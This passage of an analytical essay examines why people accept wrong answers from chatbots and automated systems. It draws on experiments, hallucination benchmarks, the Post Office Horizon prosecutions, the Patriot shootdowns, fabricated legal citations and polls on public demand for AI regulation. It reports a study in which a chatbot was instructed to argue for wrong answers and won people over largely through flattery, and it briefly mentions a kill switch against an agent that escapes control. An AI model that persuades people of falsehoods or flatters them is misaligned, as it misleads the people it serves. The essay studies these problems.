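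"Surrender" may not be the right word for all of this. The participants didn't know that the researchers had tampered with the chatbot, and they presumably expected it to be about as good as the chatbots they used at home. Someone who has found those reliable on short puzzles has a reason to accept the answer. But people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at rejecting the wrong answers, which suggests that many of the errors were detectable. People who trusted AI more followed more of the wrong answers.

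Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave believe AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Their experiments can't show this, because they provided a chatbot with all or nearly all questions, and people make few everyday decisions with a chatbot in front of them.

People working on more realistic tasks accept false information too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip using a chatbot whose answers included plausible falsehoods. Those who relied on it too much tended to read the task carelessly and copy whole paragraphs. Some hesitated over a falsehood but then accepted it.

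### Learning from experience

People can't test a chatbot on everything, so they generalise from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such generalisations. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of tasks, including law, mathematics and moral reasoning.

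For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, the changes were regular enough for software to predict. For instance, the software predicted that someone who saw a model fail a chemistry question would lower their estimate for a question about metabolism, but that seeing it answer a question about a television comedy would not change their estimate for arithmetic.

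These rules are sensible for judging people, whose abilities tend to go together. An accountant who can work out a company's tax can almost certainly add. But Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly calculated how much of any extra income people would spend, then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football match, then got an almost identical question wrong. In both cases, people who saw the model's correct answer became more confident that it would get the other question right.

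A more capable model can give worse results in use if its successes lead people to trust it with questions it can't answer. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The second can answer more questions than the first, but a user who sees it solve an advanced problem will trust it with basic calculus too and get wrong answers. Nobody would give the first model basic calculus problems. A model's value to users depends on how often it is right on the questions they choose to give it, not on all possible questions.

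Vafa and colleagues scored how well eight models' answers matched what people would expect of them. GPT-4 had the best score (0.57 out of 1) for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it was more likely right than wrong, but the worst (0.379) for users who insisted on being 99% sure. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. That may be true, but GPT-4 was only 0.013 behind the best model at the 99% level, and the expectations came from software trained on people's answers rather than from people using the models.

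Repeated use might correct these mistakes if people found out when the chatbot was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the strongest of the newer experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability on their own, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

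| Share of the time the chatbot persuaded people | Always right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each discussion | 67% | 21% |
| People did not learn the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

People learned which of the two chatbots to believe only when they received feedback. Without it, the two were equally persuasive. A chatbot that had been wrong in every conversation still persuaded people about half the time.

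People generally relied heavily on the chatbot at first and became warier only when they saw evidence that it was wrong, much as in the experiments on algorithm aversion. They also believed it more often than they believed human advisers (83% versus 65%). Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

The questions were difficult and had only two possible answers, and a group of students who tried them beforehand got just 47% right. Participants knew little that would help them judge a fluent argument. The chatbot had also been instructed to persuade them, whereas an ordinary chatbot that gets a date wrong has not been told to argue for the wrong date. But the lack of feedback is realistic, because someone who asks when a minor poet died will probably never find out that the answer was wrong.

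### What reduces overreliance, and what it costs

According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), most remedies try either to get people to weigh the evidence for themselves or to show them how reliable the system is. Links to sources could do some of both. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested them on 308 US adults, using a made-up model called Theta, the same name as in the later video experiments. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Everyone saw replies with and without an explanation, and with and without three links:

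| Theta's reply | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

In the first row, people agreed more often with Theta's wrong answers than with its correct ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound plausible.

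Explanations made people agree more with the chatbot Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources worked better. Adding them to a bare answer raised agreement when the answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong.

The case for leaving out the explanation is less clear, and it weakens as models become more accurate. With a model that is right half the time, people would get about 53% of answers right with sources alone and 52% with both sources and an explanation. With a model that is right 90% of the time, they would get 69% right with sources alone and 74% with both, assuming they behaved as they did with Theta.

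Sources had limited benefit because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Even those who did click got the answer right only 37% of the time when Theta was wrong, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. An irrelevant link, like the one about "thyme" that reassured a Copilot user, could easily make things worse.

People also agreed less often with wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction (70%) than with other wrong answers (83%). For example, Theta's answer to one question was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of about 430 million, which is about half. Even 70% is very high for answers that people could have rejected with a little arithmetic. The difference between the two rates may be partly due to the questions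 themselves, because only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction.

Expressions of uncertainty can help people judge a chatbot's answers if they accompany the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". When this wording matched the model's own probabilities, people's confidence was closer to the chatbot's actual accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers found this by selecting, after the experiment, only the cases in which the wording happened to match the probabilities, so no participant had used a chatbot that consistently matched them.

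However, participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Participants could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one. Outside the experiment, they could look up the correct answer, so the benefit might be larger.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." make people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depends on the exact wording. If a chatbot hedged every answer, people would presumably accept fewer right answers too. Ibrahim and colleagues say that current models can't reliably express how uncertain they are. The models' internal probabilities are a better guide, but in about a quarter of the pairs of right and wrong answers, the wrong answer had the higher probability.

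A more basic problem with a permanent disclaimer that a chatbot can make mistakes is that it is the same under every answer. The nearest test is an additional experiment in which Shekar and colleagues showed 100 people medical answers randomly labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. People trusted GPT-3's accurate answers less under the AI label than under the doctor label, but the label made no detectable difference to their trust in its inaccurate answers. If that result is typical, telling people to be wary of AI lowers their trust in good answers without protecting them from bad ones. That would also fit the flight-simulator experiments, where the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not reduce errors.

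Knowing how language models work has helped only a little so far. People who watched a short video about how the models work agreed with fewer self-contradictory answers, but they did not get better at spotting consistent falsehoods. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, participants who rated their knowledge of a topic highly were no better at judging whether the model was right about it.

The most effective remedy in these experiments combined money with feedback. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer, with a chance to win more, and told them after each question whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%). The experiment can't separate the effect of the money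 from that of the feedback, but Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback matters a great deal.

A chatbot that could reliably flag its own errors could have given the right answers in the first place. People can therefore realistically get feedback mainly when they see the result of following an answer, as when a computer program crashes or a cake fails to rise.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that this can reduce overreliance, but that people like such systems less. Questions that prompt users to reason about an answer can also help them spot flawed claims. A company that wants people to enjoy its chatbot has little reason to add either feature. But users can also be too cautious. *The Decision to Verify* points out that some hesitate to accept a model's predictions even when those predictions are far more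 accurate than people's, which can do as much harm as accepting bad ones.

### How reliable the leading models are now

Models have become much better at getting facts right and at declining to answer questions they would get wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on difficult factual questions in subjects such as law, health and business. The best one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% correctly. Its net score is 67 on a scale from −100 to 100, which rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones, and gives no penalty for declining to answer.

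In November 2025, soon after the test appeared, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The real improvement since then is probably larger than the change in scores, because Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy.

The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is not the share of all answers that are false. It covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and counts how often it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none:

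hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, when asked something it doesn't know, such as the year a minor poet died. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, has the third lowest, at 8%. A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since one that refused every question would never give a wrong answer.

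A very accurate model can also have a high hallucination rate. If the net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, then Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer to about 12% of the questions and a partial answer or none to about 9%. Its hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions it didn't get right, would then be roughly 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. A reader who saw only that number might think the model made up more than half of its answers.

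OpenAI publishes its own hallucination rates, but figures with that name are not necessarily comparable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that on GPT-6 Astra's launch day, OpenAI changed the model's rate from 4.2% to 2% and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate. Astra's rate was much lower than Sol's in both sets of figures.

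More trust is therefore warranted now than when most of these experiments took place. If Maria's chatbot got 98 of her 100 questions right instead of 70, her 85% confidence would be too low. She could accept every answer and end up with only two errors, but her overreliance rate would be 100% because she accepted both wrong answers. By that rate alone, she would look more gullible than before, when she accepted 24 of the 30 wrong answers.

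Those two errors would probably be harder to find, because Maria would have to check about 50 answers to catch each one, and most people would give up long before that. The remaining mistakes are also likely to be on difficult or obscure questions, where she knows least. If better models contradict themselves less, she would lose one of the few signs that made Kim and colleagues' participants suspicious. Each right answer to a hard question would also give her more reason to expect the next answer to be right.

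This is still mostly an argument, because none of these experiments compared how often people notice the mistakes of older and newer models. Fewer mistakes will usually mean less total harm, even if people catch a smaller share of them, but this may not hold if people give the chatbot riskier decisions as they come to trust it.

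## What happened when people trusted real systems

In the experiments, people who followed a wrong answer lost at most a little money. Outside the laboratory, people have gone to prison or died after someone accepted a machine's mistake. Courts and official inquiries have examined some of these cases closely, and a few of the records include sworn testimony about what people thought the machine was doing.

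### The Post Office and Horizon

From 1999 the British Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches. They entered each sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If it had less, the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference, and it prosecuted many of them. According to the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, courts relied on evidence from Horizon to convict more than 900 subpostmasters of offences such as theft and false accounting from 1999 to 2015.

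The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) found that bugs, errors and defects in Horizon sometimes made branch accounts show gains and losses that had not occurred. This happened in both the original system and the version that replaced it in 2010.

Suppose Horizon showed that a branch should have £25,000, but the subpostmaster could find only £20,000. Either someone had taken the money, someone had made a mistake at the counter, or the software was wrong. An investigator who believed the software was infallible would look only for a thief or a careless clerk. Starting with the clerk made sense for the electricity bill of 1975, but only if the investigator was willing to check the software next.

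It is less clear who at the Post Office held this belief. The inquiry's chairman, Wyn Williams, was satisfied that a number of Post Office and Fujitsu employees knew about the illusory losses, although he left the detailed evidence for a later volume. RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* reports his conclusion that the Post Office's leaders ought to have realised the system had faults but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Some people who vouched for Horizon may therefore have had doubts about it. The Post Office also had an interest in defending the system, since admitting that it could show false losses would have cast doubt on every earlier prosecution.

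Jurors are more likely to have sincerely trusted the computer, because they had no access to Fujitsu's records of known bugs. But English law bars them from revealing their deliberations, so nobody can say how many voted to convict because they thought a computer would not make such a mistake.

### The presumption that a computer was working

English law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains how the rule changed. Under the earlier rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could not accept a statement in a computer-produced document as evidence unless someone showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. They also had to show there was no good reason to think improper use had made the statement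 inaccurate.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted this because prosecutions could fail just for not meeting the section's technical requirements. The commission also accepted an argument that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data. The argument was another version of "garbage in, garbage out", and it left out faults like Horizon's, which produced believable figures from correct entries.

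Parliament repealed the section through the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, with effect from 2000. Courts then relied on a common-law presumption, one established by judges rather than Parliament, that a computer had been working correctly. A defendant who disputed the computer's evidence first had to show that the software might have been faulty. The prosecution then had to prove that it had worked.

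A subpostmaster on trial had to find signs of a fault in a system that only Fujitsu and the Post Office could inspect. Subpostmasters could see only the totals on the screen, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the information about bugs. This made the requirement harder to meet than it appears.

In its call for evidence, the government summarised the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. Judges did not need to believe that computers are infallible to apply this rule, although it sounds like that belief written into law. The presumption also saves time, because without it prosecutors might have to prove that every device that produced evidence in a routine driving case had worked.

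Keeping section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters either. Fujitsu employees gave evidence in support of Horizon at some trials, and they could presumably have testified that it was working properly. The Ministry of Justice blamed "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", in a statement reported by BCS, the British professional body for computing. That is probably right about the Post Office, but the presumption made withholding information more effective, because it left the defendant to find the fault in the system.

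In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption, and it stopped taking responses that April. It proposed that any reform should cover software-generated evidence, including evidence from AI, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readouts. In September 2026 the presumption was still in force, and the government still said on its web page that it would publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

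Probable Futures, a research project on the use of AI in law enforcement, proposed making the prosecution prove that its software was reliable, with closer scrutiny for complex probabilistic systems than for regulated devices that follow fixed rules. This would suit language models, which can produce false statements without the kind of fault section 69 was meant to exclude. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* also called for urgent reform, and pointed to a newly revealed bug in the courts' own computer system that had caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or appear missing.

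Establishing who knew what may take longer. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (mid-2026) reported that the rest of the inquiry's report was very unlikely to appear before September, and that police were waiting for it before recommending any charges.

### The Patriot missile shootings

Horizon's errors built up over weeks, so there was time to investigate them, but operators of the American Patriot missile system had about a minute to catch an error. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

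The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found problems beyond the crew's trust in the system. It found that the system's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and that the signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a fuller picture of nearby aircraft. The crew were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising general kinds of threat rather than on spotting false alarms.

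In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported that the Patriot missile system was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. The board noted that such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks, which leave little time to think. The operators therefore relied on the machine partly because of army policy, and not necessarily because of beliefs they already held.

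The Patriot shootdowns are a less clear example of automation bias than the flight-simulator experiments. Students in those experiments could check the aid by glancing at another part of the screen, but the Patriot crew had little else to go on and thought a missile might be coming towards them. Patriot batteries also intercepted Iraqi missiles during the same war. To judge whether trusting the system was a bad policy overall, investigators would have to weigh the aircraft it wrongly shot down against the missiles that hesitant operators might have let through.

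### What a lawyer thought ChatGPT was doing

In the best-documented early case of misplaced trust in a chatbot, a law firm cited several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The firm's client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart injured his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed earlier decisions showing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and his firm cited the fake ones in a March 2023 filing.

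In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel recounted Schwartz's testimony. Schwartz had about thirty years' experience, but mostly in state courts, and his firm's legal research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and "falsely assumed" that it was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue his side, then to provide supporting cases, and then to show him more.

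Schwartz had much the same idea of ChatGPT as the "super searcher" group in Zhang and colleagues' interviews and the people in the Searchlight survey who chose the database answer. His testimony also shows how someone can keep this idea despite evidence against it. He searched for one of the decisions, *Varghese*, but could not find it. Someone who knew that language models can invent things might have stopped there, but Schwartz said he thought ChatGPT was finding the case somewhere. "Maybe it's unpublished", he suggested, or perhaps it was hard to access.

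He later asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist". This was hardly independent confirmation, because the second answer came from the same model as the first. Asking again might have been a reasonable check if ChatGPT had been a search engine.

Schwartz was trying to avoid punishment, so he had a reason to describe all this as an honest misunderstanding. By early May, Avianca's lawyers had written that they could not find the cases, and the court had ordered his firm to produce copies. Castel called it "highly dubious" that Schwartz still could not imagine ChatGPT inventing cases at that point. He found that Schwartz and his colleague Peter LoDuca had acted in bad faith, and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

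Schwartz's account of his original mistake is easier to believe than his account of what he thought later. A lawyer who knew the cases were fake would have taken an absurd risk by citing them to a judge who could look them up. The mistake also had other causes. Schwartz might not have used ChatGPT at all if he'd had better access to federal cases. LoDuca, who signed the document, had not used ChatGPT for it. He checked the style but none of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

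Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem of AI errors in court filings has persisted despite court orders, formal ethical guidance and training courses, so lawyers can no longer plausibly say that nobody warned them. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who submitted quotations that did not exist in the decisions he cited, even though he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When someone pointed out the error, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He presumably knew that AI could be wrong, so haste seems a more likely explanation than ignorance.

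Some people may not realise that they are relying on a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a guest post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, quotes a Guardian report about a senior English prosecutor who cited an invented case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer shown during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". Someone who believes that chatbots are unreliable could still accept an invented case in that position, thinking that a search engine had found it.

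### Counting the invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Earlier counts from Cronkite News (2025) and Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, show how quickly it grew and who was responsible for the American cases:

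| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases worldwide | 486 | 2,184 |
| Cases in the United States | 324 | 1,492 |
| US cases involving people representing themselves | 189 | 885 |
| US cases involving lawyers | 128 | 587 |

The total more than quadrupled in a year, but the share of American cases involving people representing themselves hardly changed, from 58% in 2025 to 59% in 2026. Of the 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed British incidents in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), 64% involved people representing themselves and 18% involved lawyers.

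As Lee also warns, these shares do not show that untrained people are more gullible than lawyers. Nobody knows how many people in each group used AI and got everything right. Cost also matters, since people often represent themselves because getting a lawyer isn't an option, as Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. They may use a chatbot they only half trust because they would otherwise have no help.

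A case gets into the database only if the AI invented something, a person submitted it, someone noticed, and the court discussed it in a decision. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. It leaves out lawyers who caught an invented case before filing and lawyers whose invented case fooled everybody. The database does include warnings and some cases in which nobody confirmed that AI was used.

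It also rarely shows which system made the mistake. Of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, Vaquill AI found a named tool in only 117. About half of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, but some named products designed for lawyers. These products typically search for real documents before answering, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research finding that they still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. A lawyer who thought such a tool was looking up cases would have been partly right, but could still have cited something false.

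The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth quarter up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

The fall is probably real, but the latest figure is likely to rise. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but listed only 117 for the fourth quarter so far, so at least 33 of the additions dated from before October. More late additions may follow. The fall may also have occurred because lawyers are checking more carefully, or because judges are less inclined to write about a problem that no longer surprises them.

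Newer models have not always invented fewer citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. Early versions of GPT-4o invented citations much less often than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, did worse than those versions and invented 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a document with 15 citations would have about a 64% chance of containing at least one invented citation.

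Hicks reports that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work. If many of them had copied citations into court documents without checking, there should have been far more than 587 American cases involving lawyers. Either most lawyers check their citations, or they use AI for other tasks, or many invented citations go unnoticed. The database cannot show which explanation matters most.

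This is less of a problem with scientific papers, because researchers can check every reference without waiting for someone to complain. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the citations in 2025 were hallucinated. That is about one in 755 of all the references audited, and the rate for 2025 alone must have been higher because the audit also covered other years.

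Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of these errors. If courts are similar, Charlotin's database is missing many cases, though courts may catch more because opposing lawyers have a reason to look for false citations. We also can't tell from the audit what the scientists believed. A scientist might have trusted the chatbot completely, or might have meant to check the references and run out of time.

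### Do people click on the sources?

Records of ordinary browsing include the many occasions when nothing went wrong. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used data from 900 US adults who had agreed to let an app track their browsing. These adults made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. The researchers repeated each search in April, and 18% produced an AI summary above the results.

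| What people did next | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked on a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People clicked a source cited in the summary in about one of every hundred visits, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, about four in ten people clicked at least one source, but they knew they were being studied. The first figure counts visits and the second counts people, but both suggest that most links go unused.

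The kind of search also affects whether people click on a result, so fewer clicks on searches with AI summaries don't prove that the summaries make people stop checking. Only 8% of searches of one or two words produced a summary, compared with 60% of those that began with a question word such as "who" or "why". Someone who types the name of a bank wants its website and will click on a result whatever appears above it, while someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may never have planned to click on anything. To measure the summary's effect, researchers would need to show it to some people and hide it from others who had typed the same search.

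The method could also have missed some checking. Pew Research Center collected at most three source links from each summary, and Google may have shown different sources in April than in March. If someone searched again to check the first answer, the study would have counted this as continuing to search, not as checking. Even without a summary, people clicked on a result in only 15% of visits, so they were not investigating every answer before AI summaries arrived.

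Rarely checking the summaries can be sensible if they are usually right and little depends on them. Pew did not measure how accurate the summaries were, what people wanted the information for, or whether they believed it. If someone looked up when a minor poet died, read the year in the summary and closed the browser, the data would look the same whether or not the year was right and whether or not they used it.

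## What oversight the public asks for, and which beliefs lie behind it

People who rarely check a machine's answers themselves may still want someone else to oversee it. Ten years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, large majorities of Europeans thought robots needed careful management, and majorities in several countries now favor laws, appeals and independent regulators. It is much harder to show that beliefs about machines lead to these demands.

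### Careful management since 2012

The longest series of answers comes from Eurobarometer, whose interviewers ask people whether they agree with a list of statements. In 2012 and 2014, one statement was that robots are a form of technology that requires careful management. By 2017 it had become "Robots and artificial intelligence are technologies that require careful management."

The first two figures below come from Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015), the third from the Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*, and the last from the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025).

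| Year | Technology in the statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Robots | 91% |
| 2014 | Robots | 89% |
| 2017 | Robots and AI | 88% |
| 2024 | Robots and AI | 84% |

Agreement has gradually declined from a very high level. The share who disagreed rose from 7% in 2017 to 12% in 2024. In the 2024 survey of 26,415 people in 27 countries, 51% totally agreed and about a third tended to agree.

The statement is too vague to show what kind of oversight people wanted. "Careful management" could mean a law, an industry standard or a foreman watching the robot. It is also hard to disagree with, whatever kind of oversight a person prefers.

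In *Preliminary Survey Results*, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the question invites agreement. In January and February 2023, they asked 13,350 people in the United States and ten European countries a version about AI alone. In Europe, 92% agreed, including 68% who totally agreed. Both figures were higher than in the Eurobarometer surveys before and after.

The gap could exist because opinion rose after ChatGPT appeared and then fell, or because the surveys differed. Dreksler and colleagues included the United Kingdom, which had left the EU before the 2024 Eurobarometer, and surveyed fewer than half as many countries. They also excluded people who failed two attention checks. The Eurobarometer figures are the better guide to the European trend because they come from one series, although its wording and the countries it covered also changed.

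In the United States, agreement rose from 83% in 2018 to 91% in 2023. Much of that rise may have come from people who previously had no opinion, since the share who answered "I don't know" fell by six points. The rise in the share who totally agreed, from 52% to 71%, is more impressive. More than eight in ten Americans already agreed four years before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have created this demand.

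### What people ask for now

More specific questions are available from Britain, where the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research organisations, have surveyed the public twice. The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* gives the results of the first survey, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* gives those of the second, which covered 3,513 people in late 2024:

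| View | 2022–23 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations would make me more comfortable with AI | 62% | 72% |
| Procedures for appealing AI decisions would make me more comfortable | 59% | 65% |
| Humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them | 31% | 37% |
| An accurate AI decision is more important than an explanation | 10% | 8% |

The first two rows are about comfort, which is not quite the same as demand for oversight. Someone who is comfortable with AI might still want a law, and someone who would feel better with a law might think it not worth the trouble.

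Other answers in the second survey are clearer. 88% considered it important for the government or a regulator to be able to take an AI product out of use if it posed a risk of serious harm, instead of leaving this to private companies alone. Asked who should be most responsible for safe use, 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies that develop AI, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.

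Support for a regulator extends beyond Britain. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries in 2024 and 2025. In every country, a majority favored an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to over 80% in the United Kingdom.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult US citizens in February and March 2026. Of these, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount, and 8% too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said too little.

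That same February, Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten also lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. These answers are consistent with the demand for regulation, since a person who thinks the government has done too little about AI has good reason to doubt that it will regulate it well.

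As early as 2018, a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, described in MIT Technology Review's *Americans want to regulate AI but don't trust anyone to do it*, found no federal or international agency, company, nonprofit or university that more than half of respondents trusted to develop and manage AI. Respondents trusted technology companies and nonprofits to regulate AI more than they trusted government to do so.

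Many people who use AI also want rules for it. In the Annenberg survey, 67% of respondents had used AI at least a few times in the past month, and 65% thought the government had done too little, so at least 32% must have been in both groups.

Pollsters often leave out a policy's drawbacks, which makes the policy easier to support. In a survey for Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, 2,036 Americans rated principles for a good future with AI, then rated them again with a drawback attached, such as higher costs for taxpayers. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to give up some control. But support for the priorities people cared about most, including child safety and corporate accountability, held up when the researchers stated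 the drawbacks.

### What each belief would predict

If people chose policies on the basis of what they think machines are like, different beliefs should lead to different demands:

| Someone who believes that machines... | has a reason to want |
|---|---|
| do not make mistakes | little checking of their answers |
| do exactly what they are told | rules for the people who build, own and instruct them |
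| may turn against people | pauses, bans and the power to shut them down |
| often make mistakes | testing, warning labels, human review and compensation for harm |

The first prediction describes the public as a whole poorly. Few people want AI left without oversight, although a minority might still think that its answers need no checking. People who believe machines are infallible could also want strict rules for reasons unrelated to errors. For example, many of them would worry more about a perfectly accurate system for tracking workers' movements than about an unreliable one.

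The other three beliefs are harder to tell apart, because most popular policies would suit more than one of them. For example, someone who fears a machine revolt would want regulators to have the power to stop a harmful product, but regulators also need that power for faulty household appliances. The British question covered products that pose a risk of serious harm, whatever the cause, so we can't assume that the 88% expect machines to rebel.

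The belief that machines make mistakes can give people a reason to want appeals, but so can the belief that machines do exactly what they are told. Suppose a benefits office uses a program that rejects anyone who has missed two appointments, and it rejects a woman who missed both because she was in hospital. The program followed its rule correctly, but she still needs a person who can set the rule aside.

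In Britain, 60% of people surveyed were concerned about whether AI that assesses claims for welfare benefits would account for differences between individuals. In the 1971 Canadian survey, 69% agreed that computers could cause serious errors by ignoring human factors. The questions are too different to show a trend, but people had recognisably the same worry more than fifty years apart.

The demand to slow AI down fits the rebellion belief best. Gottfried and colleagues found that about two-thirds of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, and only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. However, people could say this because of their job, their children's homework or the quality of search results. Sacchi and Buzzelli report that California's governor has asked state authorities to consider a "kill switch" for the most advanced models. People could also want this without believing that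 AI will rebel, because a switch would be useful against an agent that has escaped control, whether or not it has hostile aims.

The trade-off survey gives a small clue about how much the fear of losing control of AI influences what people want. An international agreement to limit dangerous AI would require every country to accept some restrictions. Someone who seriously expected machines to overpower humanity should be willing to accept them, yet support for cooperation fell by more than a quarter when the United States had to give up control. The people who changed their minds may not have been those who feared AI most, or they may have feared China's AI more than America's.

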